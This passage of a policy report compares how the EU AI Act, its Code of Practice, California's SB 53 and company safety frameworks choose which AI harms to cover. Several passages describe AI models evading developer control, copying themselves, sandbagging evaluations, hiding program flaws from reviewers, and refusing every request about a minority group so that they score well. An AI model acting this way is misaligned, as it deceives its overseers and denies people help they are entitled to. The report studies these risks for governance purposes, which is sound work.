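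Environmental harm fits neither route, because a data centre's emissions do not make a product such as a toy dangerous or deny anyone a job. The opening paragraph of the Commission's original proposal gave health, safety and fundamental rights as examples of the interests the law would protect, according to the comparison of amendments in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*. By the text in Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), negotiators had added democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection to that paragraph, but they did not add the environment to the test in Article 6. In 2023 the European Parliament had proposed that AI used in critical infrastructure count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk to the environment, but the final Act does not include this.

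The Act has a few weaker provisions on the environment, none of which makes a system high-risk. Companies must document how much energy their general-purpose models use, developers of high-risk systems must report incidents that seriously damage the environment, and voluntary codes may cover sustainability.

This history complicates the idea that harms need a legal precedent, because the EU has a great deal of environmental law. Environmental harm was at a disadvantage because the drafters borrowed their method from product safety law, which is concerned with whether a particular product might hurt someone.

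Product law later became a reason to reduce the Act's duties. During the 2026 negotiations over amendments, the European Parliament raised concerns about overlap between the Act and product rules. In an April note, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that member states did not support a radical change that would largely exempt medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules. The Council warned that this would make the law more fragmented and less certain, and offered a compromise.

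The amended AI Act text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets the Commission limit a duty under the Act where product law gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Council of the EU explains in the introduction to its version that product law may already achieve the same level of protection. The amendments also removed the machinery directive from the main list in Annex I. AI systems in regulated products had been put on the high-risk list because of product law, which lawmakers used a few years later to justify lighter duties for some of them.

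### The Code of Practice's list of systemic risks

The AI Act also requires companies to assess "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. It defines these as risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A Code of Practice lists these risks in detail. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other means.

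Independent experts wrote the Code between late 2024 and July 2025. They received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, and they explained many of the changes in notes on the later drafts. Readers can therefore follow one harm, discrimination, from draft to draft.

The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale, illegal discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to both qualifications (CDT, 2024). It argued that "large-scale" could give companies an excuse to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect, and that "illegal" was too narrow, partly because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to AI models. Drafters who borrow a legal definition save themselves work, but they also take on its limits and uncertainties.

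The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination as one of five required risks and listed the considerations behind the choice. Some concerned the harm itself, such as whether it could happen quickly or would be hard to reverse. Three were practical: major international frameworks recognise the risk, companies can assess it, and someone has already shown that parts of it can be assessed. The practical considerations favour risks already on other lists, a clear example of the inertia that Ballreich and colleagues found in medical research funding.

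The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the required list. The table shows how each version treated several risks.

| Risk | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control | Must assess | Must assess | Must assess |
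| Discrimination | Must assess | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Privacy | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Environment | Must consider | Consider as appropriate | Must consider |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Must consider |

The drafters gave two reasons for the shorter list in March. They wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by existing laws, namely the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

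After the change, companies had to define levels of unacceptable risk only for the four required risks. They had to assess any other risk only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to advanced capabilities. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EU's Code* (2025) warned that a company could also refuse to tell businesses that build on its model about any optional risk it had not selected.

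CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examined the laws in turn and argued that they left gaps:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished systems, and a system built on a powerful model may not be in any regulated category. If it is, its developer must reduce only those risks that the system's own design can reduce, which may exclude a bias in the underlying model.
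- Whether the GDPR applies to a model depends on a case-by-case judgement about whether the model is anonymous.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

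CDT also disputed the argument about capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but could be more prejudiced against it. If so, at least one kind of discrimination can get worse as models become more capable. (CDT was wrong on one point, since it wrote that the draft left out environmental risks altogether. They were in the optional list.)

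Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also objected. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, they wrote that they had never intended to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, made the opposite complaint in its comment *EU AI Act*, arguing that requiring companies to assess the four risks would exclude smaller developers and that companies should be able to focus on more immediate concerns.

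Existing law is a weak explanation for the choice of these four risks, because laws already address three of them. International treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and hacking is a crime throughout the EU. The AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems, and the drafters used the Commission's guidelines on that prohibition to help define "harmful manipulation". Laws against weapons and hacking mostly punish the attacker and place few duties on the company whose model helped, which the drafters could cite as a reason to keep those risks. But as CDT pointed out, the laws on discrimination and privacy also place few duties on the model's developer. The test of whether a risk is specific to advanced capabilities better separates the kept risks from the omitted ones, though not perfectly, as CDT's example shows.

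The final text partly reversed the change. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the same four required risks but also requires companies to list other possible systemic risks, drawing on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, the environment, public mental health and concentration of power. If a company identifies one of these as systemic, it must develop scenarios and analyse the risk, as it does for the required four. However, the company decides whether a risk is systemic, and the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities.

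The cause of these changes is harder to establish. A drafting record shows when the wording changed and what reasons the drafters gave, but not whether those were their real reasons. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a law firm's commentary on the third draft, reports that several large AI companies had said they would not sign the previous version. The drafters may have shortened the list to win them over and used existing law as a respectable justification. They may equally have found the legal argument convincing, in which case the companies benefited from a change they did not cause.

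The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act were all in force before the drafters made discrimination a required risk, and they were still in force when the final text restored some attention to it. Because these laws stayed the same, they cannot by themselves explain why the list changed twice. The drafters could have learned more about the laws between versions, but something also prompted them to look again, and pressure from companies and then from civil society is an obvious candidate. We can't know from the record what they would have done if the GDPR had never existed.

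### What counts as catastrophic under SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". According to the bill's digest on CalMatters, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines which harms companies must write about.

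According to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly gives two further conditions. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do at least one of the things on a short list:

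- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk has to both reach the threshold and involve one of these kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the threshold and the kinds of conduct as four separate possibilities, which would make the definition much broader than it is.

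Most of the list borrows from existing law. For theft, the legislature could refer to the crime that people commit instead of writing a definition for AI. Legislators also included evading control, although no criminal statute dealt with software that escapes its developer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes the bill as an attempt to put an expert report's recommendations into law, so a report can evidently substitute in part for legal precedent.

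Earlier versions of the bill had different limits. A previous California State Assembly committee analysis gave a threshold of more than 100 people. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes wording that covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature broadened the definition by lowering the number of victims required, but narrowed it by removing schemes and courses of conduct. If an AI system stole $100 from each of 20 million people over two years, the thefts would total $2 billion and could be part of one scheme, but it would be difficult to call them a single incident.

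The definition excludes slow harms even when they are very large. If pollution from power plants that supply data centres killed several hundred people over a decade, the deaths would exceed the threshold but would not come from a single incident or from any listed conduct. A hiring system that unfairly rejected a million applicants would meet no part of the definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activities of the federal government.

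The narrow definition does not prove that legislators considered other harms unimportant. California regulates discrimination separately, and its civil rights rules on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025. A review of SB 53 alone would find no coverage of discrimination and miss these detailed rules. But the rules don't deal with large-scale theft by AI, so they can't explain why the legislature removed schemes and courses of conduct.

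### Harms without a legal template

A legal claim usually needs an act, someone responsible for it, someone it injured, and evidence that connects them. The EU's new ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent fits this pattern, because there is an image, a person in it and a system that made it. Hung and colleagues find that coverage tends to be thin where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible.

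Multi-agent risks, which nine federal documents mention, are an example. Two competing shops could use AI agents to set prices, and the agents could learn to keep prices high without exchanging a message. Under competition law, collusion generally requires an agreement, but neither shop would have made one, and each could truthfully say that its agent was only trying to increase profits. Customers would overpay by small amounts and probably never find out. Hung and colleagues note that the rules on agents' contractual obligations and on responsibility for the harm they do are still underdeveloped.

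The devaluation of human effort poses a similar problem. An illustrator who loses work to image generators may not be able to identify the customer who would have hired them or the generated picture that replaced theirs. Copyright protects particular works but does not guarantee demand for an illustrator's services. No federal document treats this harm in detail.

Loss of control shows that a harm can get onto a list without a precedent. It is required in the Code of Practice and appears in SB 53. Like harms that the law already handles well, it could happen suddenly and be traced to one model and the company that built it. The second draft of the Code listed among its considerations whether harm could happen quickly and whether a small number of events could cause it. It also listed irreversible and compounding harms, which can be slow, so speed was not a strict requirement. Having an identifiable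 event and a responsible company may matter more than having an existing statute, although three drafting histories are too few to establish this.

Drafting notes are also unrepresentative, because they cover only harms that someone proposed. If a harm was kept off the agenda, which Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision, there are no notes on it. Even when a harm was included, the notes may not explain why. Concentration of power was added to the Code only in the final version, which has no notes explaining the changes, although the second and third drafts do.

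Legislators can also create a template for a diffuse harm. Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, the federal government limits the concentration of certain pollutants in the air, and states decide how much each source must reduce its emissions, so nobody has to prove which factory made which person ill. Lawmakers could do something similar for the electricity and water that data centres use, since both are easy to meter. The lack of a template can explain why the first documents on a new harm are vague, but it doesn't explain as well why neglect continues after someone has proposed a workable rule.

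## Surveys of safety tests and the effect of measurability

AI risk frameworks are more likely to set definite limits on harms that engineers can test for. But ease of measurement does not determine which harms get listed. Any data centre can meter its electricity, yet environmental harm appears in only 38 of the 684 federal documents. Several developers list the danger that people could lose control of an AI system, although nobody has a reliable test for it.

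### From tests to thresholds

A company writing a frontier safety framework has to define "dangerous" precisely enough for its staff to act on, and it usually does so with a threshold. OpenAI, for example, treats a model as highly capable in biology if it could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The staff then need a test to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. If there is no such test, the company can leave the harm out of the framework or describe it in general terms without saying how much of it would be too much.

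OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes measurability an explicit condition. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
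- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

In April 2025, OpenAI decided that three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the model's scores with thresholds it chose in advance. An internal safety group can then ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies.

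Nuclear weapons could kill a great many people, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a set of "research categories", which have no thresholds in its framework. One reason is the lack of a good test, since nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI also mentioned physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons and tests whether they do.

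Some omissions have other causes. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the same framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and because many of the remedies require action by society as a whole. It did not say that persuasion was impossible to measure.

The other outcome, a general statement, is common in model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe a model's uses and limits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the cards' safety sections frequently rely on disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how the model was tested or when it failed. Such a disclaimer is still a mention in a coverage count, so a lack of tests should reduce the depth of coverage more than its breadth.

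### How attention leads to tests

Attention to a harm can also bring money for measuring it. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender from the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Five of the tender's six lots pay for work on particular risks. Four cover the required risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation), and the fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks.

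FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the lot on weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), it and its partners will spend three years developing risk models, thresholds and evaluation tools, building on existing tests. Lawmakers therefore had some idea of how to measure this risk when they put it into the rules, but they paid for much of the measurement afterwards.

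Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten representatives of AI developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* One interviewee said that people pay more attention to measuring sensitive content, such as hate speech, because it is better known and more visible than other social impacts. The same interviewee also found it easier to measure.

If well-covered harms have many tests, we can't tell from that alone whether the tests led to the coverage or the coverage led to the tests. Harms that have one without the other are more informative.

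### Which harms have tests

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) distinguished three levels of testing: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. It found that most tests stay at the first level. A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh et al., 2024), reviewed more than 200 evaluations and again found that most covered only the model itself, not where or how people would use it. Some risks had no tests at all, and few tests dealt with images, audio or video.

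Later surveys looked at benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked whether popular benchmarks could provide the evidence that the EU's Code of Practice requires. They reviewed the documentation of five large developers, chose five benchmarks that the developers use and added a newer one. They then used a language model to sort the benchmarks' 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists.

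On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with a model's tendency to state false information as fact, and 31.2% with unreliable performance. No questions dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, all of which matter for loss of control.

That zero is not very surprising, because most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and multiple-choice questions are a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer. More specialised tests exist. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) looked at tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and rated the coverage of autonomy and control risks as moderate to high. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) assembled test items from 19 public benchmarks for all four of the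 Code's required risks, including loss of control. The three studies looked at different benchmarks, so we can't conclude that testing for loss of control grew from nothing in a year.

The survey of agent benchmarks also rated coverage of multi-agent risks as high, but only nine federal documents mention these risks. The tests may be too recent for legislators to have noticed them, or they may address narrower problems than the Repository's subdomain covers.

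To examine who does the testing, Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from outside researchers. They scored seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report got 0 for a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results.

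Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The team found outside studies by searching for the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so studies that ignored a subject were unlikely to lower that subject's average, while a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. Outside evaluations also can't replace developers' reporting on every subject. Anyone with access to a model can check its answers for bias, but only the developer knows how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned this kind of work, and outside researchers hardly covered it either.

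Sensitive content received the most consistent reporting from both groups. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps for privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods, which fits the measurability explanation well. (They did not judge whether the reported tests were any good, and they left out joint evaluations with government institutes because those mostly concerned other subjects, such as biosecurity.)

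Tests also concentrate on harms that their designers already expect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test for known risks in predetermined ways, for example with a fixed list of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar problems. Only two have designs that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour. A risk framework that includes only harms with an established test will therefore reproduce the test designers' expectations.

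### What a test score leaves out

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A maths exam with long word problems, for example, may partly measure reading speed. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading, and that poor tests can lead to poorly founded policy.

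Hateful language is easy to score in a single answer. A researcher sends a model a few thousand prompts, has people or software label each answer, and reports the percentage that are hateful. This percentage can fall while the total number of hateful answers rises. Suppose a developer reduces it from 2% to 1% while use of the model grows from one million answers a day to ten million. If real requests resemble the test prompts, the number of hateful answers rises from 20,000 a day to 100,000.

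Even that number doesn't measure the harm to society. A hateful answer may go to a novelist who asked for a villain's speech, or it may end up in thousands of messages to the same person. To measure the harm, researchers would have to find out who saw the text, whether the people it attacked became afraid or stopped taking part in public discussion, and how much abuse they would have received without AI. A test of single answers provides none of this information. It can also reward the wrong behaviour, since a model that refuses every request mentioning a minority group would get a perfect score but refuse to help someone report abuse against that group.

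Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction, which takes account of how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The model refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful or toxic content, and such requests made up 0.14% of a collection of real conversations. The result is 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 7 in every 100,000 requests. For sexual content, the refusal rate was 84.8% and the share of requests 5.93%, which gives about 900 in 100,000. The two refusal rates look fairly similar, but the estimated exposure differs by a factor of about 130. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content and a higher one for violence than their own inputs give. They seem to have swapped the two shares of requests, but the differences are large in either case.)

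The correction still treats every harmful answer as equally bad. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

A model's score for the same harm can also change with its set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the same models in different set-ups, including one that splits a task into parts, processes them separately and combines the results. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, this set-up lowered the share of safe answers by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that tested only the plain model could therefore meet its own threshold but sell a product whose set-up would have failed.

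*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a different paper from the similarly titled review of 445 articles, adds that most measures in AI ethics test one component, usually the model or its answers, and miss harms that several components cause together. For instance, a company can train a hiring model on carefully balanced data and still have an unfair hiring process because managers ignore the model's recommendations for some applicants.

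When a harm enters a framework because a test for it exists, the framework can end up covering only the part of the harm that the test measures. For example, a framework may have a detailed entry on "toxicity" that concerns only the wording of answers, and a coverage count will still show toxicity as well covered.

### Energy use and loss of control

How easy a harm is to measure only partly predicts whether risk frameworks cover it. Frameworks list cyberattacks, which testers can measure by giving a model a simulated network and seeing whether it breaks in. They omit concentration of power, for which testers have no comparable way to check whether AI will leave a few companies with too much power. But frameworks also omit energy use, which is easy to measure, and list loss of control, which is hard to measure.

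| | Often listed | Rarely listed |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to measure | Cyberattacks | Environmental harm from energy use |
| Harder to measure | Loss of control | Concentration of power |

The table applies best to company frameworks and to laws on the most advanced models. For example, the EU's Code and California's SB 53 both include loss of control, but neither requires companies to set limits on energy use. The contrast is weaker in federal documents, which mention AI pursuing its own goals no more often than environmental harm.

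Developers have shown that they can report on energy. The next table gives the average level of detail in their release reports, on the scale from 0 to 3. These averages were calculated from the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published, weighted by the number of models.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Sensitive content | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
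| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In 2022, developers reported on environmental impact in more detail than on sensitive content. Their environmental reporting then declined, even though electricity use had not become harder to measure, and by 2025 it was no better than their reporting on privacy, for which good methods are lacking. Some of the decline comes from a changing mix of companies, and the 2022 sample was small, at 17 models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer. They conclude that reporting is feasible when an organisation wants to do it. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies kept quiet to avoid looking bad.

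Developers could report their energy use without settling how much environmental harm it causes, how much of a data centre's consumption belongs to a particular model, or how many kilowatt-hours are too many. They report rates of toxic answers without knowing how much harm the answers do, and by that standard energy is at least as measurable as toxicity. The environmental harm itself is harder to measure because it depends on how the electricity was generated, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers will not even disclose the zip code of a data centre.

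OpenAI's five criteria suggest a better explanation than measurability for why energy use is missing from its list of tracked risks. The criteria apply to capabilities, meaning things a model can do or help someone do, and electricity consumption is not a capability, however precisely it is measured. Even without that restriction, the harm from energy use would have trouble qualifying as "net new", because people were burning fossil fuels long before 2021.

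Testing for loss of control is difficult for a different reason, which is that a capable model might interfere with the test. OpenAI calls one version of this "sandbagging", when a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real use. At the highest of the three risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether a model is evading human control, so a reassuring test result would be very weak evidence that it isn't.

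OpenAI included loss of control in this second framework even though no one yet had a dependable test for the whole risk. It published the framework in May 2026 to meet specific legal obligations, and it describes the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. The risk is partly measurable, because testers can examine parts of it, such as whether a model can hide a flaw in a program from expert reviewers.

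OpenAI removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. A year later it included harmful manipulation in the new document, even though it says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The law had changed in between, when the EU's Code came out and made manipulation a required risk.

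Loss of control and manipulation are listed even though they are hard to measure, while energy use is left out even though it can be measured. Measurability does seem to help a harm get a threshold, however. In OpenAI's newer framework, cyberattacks have three definite tiers, loss of control has three provisional ones, and harmful manipulation has none. This evidence is limited because it comes from one company's documents. The published version is also a summary for EU purposes, so a fuller internal version may contain more.

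In federal documents, how easily a risk can be measured does not predict very well how deeply it is covered. Security vulnerabilities are among the easiest risks to test for, but only 22% of the documents that mention them go into detail. The figure is 26% for AI pursuing its own goals and 44% for lack of transparency, which is hard to quantify. This is probably because a bill can describe a remedy in detail, such as a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, without any test of the model.

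### Whether frameworks should list only what they can test

Some people would defend the bias towards measurable harms because a short list of harms with real tests may protect people better than a long list without them. If a company promises to avoid "unacceptable effects on society", its staff will not know when to stop a release, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the promise. The disclaimers in model cards can likewise mention a harm without committing their author to anything. Attention is also limited, and NIST warns that unrealistic expectations about eliminating risk can waste scarce resources.

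This is a good argument for requiring tests before a harm can trigger a halt to development. It is a weaker argument for leaving harms without good tests out of the document altogether, because that would disproportionately exclude harms that build up slowly or involve many people and systems. A test before release examines one model at one moment, but NIST notes that some risks are latent at one stage and grow as systems change, and that laboratory measurements may differ from what happens in real use.

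Suppose a company reviews a new model only if it would raise total electricity use by more than 15%. Ten successive releases that each add 10% would all pass without review, and together they would multiply consumption by 2.6. The rule would fail even if every measurement were accurate, because it applies to each release separately and not to the total. People's dependence on AI advice could grow in the same way, but there is no meter for it, so nobody could add up the total even afterwards.

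OpenAI's fifth criterion has a similar effect. It excludes gradual harms that could still feasibly be repaired, although the best time to act is while repair is possible. OpenAI could reply that reparable harms are less urgent by definition and that it handles many of them through other policies. That is fair for a framework about extreme dangers, but the exclusion becomes a problem when lawmakers or other companies copy the list as if it covered everything important.

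Companies can also assess a harm without testing the model. The EU Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, tells companies to gather other evidence too, for example from expert panels, forecasts of energy use and surveys of people a model may affect. Companies can express their estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks when scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

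The Code is stricter about deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Companies must define measurable tiers for each of the four required risks. They may use other criteria only if a risk is outside those four and tiers do not suit it. Concentration of power could therefore qualify for the exception, but loss of control and harmful manipulation cannot, even though reliable tests for those two do not yet exist. The drafters may have wanted to force companies to develop the tests. The danger is that companies will instead base their tiers on whatever is easiest to measure.

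OpenAI's research categories are a compromise for dangers the company cannot yet measure well. OpenAI names each danger, says that it could cause severe harm, and commits to working on tests for it, which lets readers see that the danger is unresolved. However, the framework sets no deadline for moving a danger out of these categories, so a harm that is hard to measure could stay there indefinitely.

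## Company frameworks, government priorities and institutional incentives

AI companies choose which dangers their frontier safety frameworks cover, and most choose from the same four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind lists concentrated power, which the Delphi experts considered almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. Self-interest could explain the omission, because companies pay to prevent the harms they list, and most of the others fall on other people. But companies have also listed dangers that cost them a lot to prevent, and new laws have changed their lists. Governments have also removed harms from official lists for political reasons.

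### Twelve frameworks compared

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published one. The study used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. One researcher scored the first three groups for every company, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked all the results for consistency. The team worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42.

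Anthropic had the highest overall score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Low scores were expected, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing new practices.

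The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Companies did best at covering known risks, where OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Stelling and colleagues looked for four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, including AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind covered all four. OpenAI still scored higher, apparently because the score depends on detail as well as breadth, and OpenAI divides loss of control into narrower dangers, such as a model that copies itself or undermines its safeguards.

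Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, and most don't explain why they leave out the rest. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere did explain that it rejected nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because studies of their likelihood lack mature methods. Stelling and colleagues write that OpenAI does not explain why excluded risks fail its criteria. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI does give reasons for dropping persuasion and for moving nuclear weapons to its research categories, though it doesn't address each of the five criteria.

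No company scored above 10% for trying to discover unidentified kinds of risk. A company that starts with familiar dangers and has no procedure for finding others will tend to keep the same list. Google DeepMind has since written that it continues to assess whether other areas of severe risk exist, but does not describe how.

When Stelling and colleagues graded companies' frameworks, they looked for four kinds of danger. Discrimination, privacy, environmental harm, unemployment and concentrated power were not among them, so a company could leave them all out without losing marks for coverage. We have to read the frameworks themselves to find out whether companies list these harms.

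### What the main developers list now

The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A threshold is a level of capability at which a company requires extra safeguards or a closer assessment.

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
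| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Listed, no thresholds of their own | Same thresholds as other weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds | Thresholds | Threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Thresholds | Part of loss of control | Thresholds |
| Models that evade human control | Research only | Provisional thresholds | Early-warning threshold |
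| Harmful manipulation | Dropped | Listed, no thresholds | Provisional threshold |
| Concentrated power, environmental harm, unemployment, discrimination | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company said in August 2026 that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Google was also using its framework in the autumn. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes assessments against the framework's weapons thresholds.

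Anthropic's list has a similar emphasis. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research. They chose the policy over the separate compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 because the policy was more comprehensive. Anthropic released a new version of the policy in February 2026, too late for the grading.

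OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's current lists closely match the four required risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Other companies can easily copy the list because METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a framework template based mainly on the Code. OpenAI names none of the Code's further examples of risks, such as discrimination and concentration of power, in the Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the Code. The company may have considered them in internal documents and decided they did not qualify, but the public can't check.

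### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google adds manipulation

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about nearly the same danger in 2025. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion, along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI judged persuasion not severe enough and dropped it, partly because its definition of severe harm counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A campaign that used AI to swing a national election might kill nobody and destroy no property, so it would not obviously count, however much it damaged democracy. The Delphi study, by contrast, had a separate scale for damage to democratic norms.

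OpenAI still addressed persuasion in other ways. It said that its rules for model behaviour prohibit using its products to manipulate political views, and that it investigates influence operations. It also supported state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. But persuasion no longer had a threshold that could delay a release. OpenAI also left it out of the research categories, which are for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

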